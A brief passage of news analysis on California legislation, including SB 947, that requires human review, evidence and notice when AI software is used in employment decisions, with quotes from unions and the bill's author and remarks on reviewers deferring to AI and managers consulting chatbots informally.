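
Unions and their allies focus on errors like these and on who is responsible for them. Supporters of the first bill said that "bosses should have souls", according to Fisher Phillips. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote both bills, said in a statement quoted by ITPro that AI systems have been "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments". Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions, called the new law an example for other states.

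A human signature alone may not prevent many of those errors, since reviewers often follow the AI. SB 947's evidence and notice requirements seem more useful, because a worker who learns that software played the main role can ask what data it used and challenge a mistake. These requirements will be hardest to apply where managers consult chatbots on their own, because HR can't send a notice about a tool it doesn't know they used.
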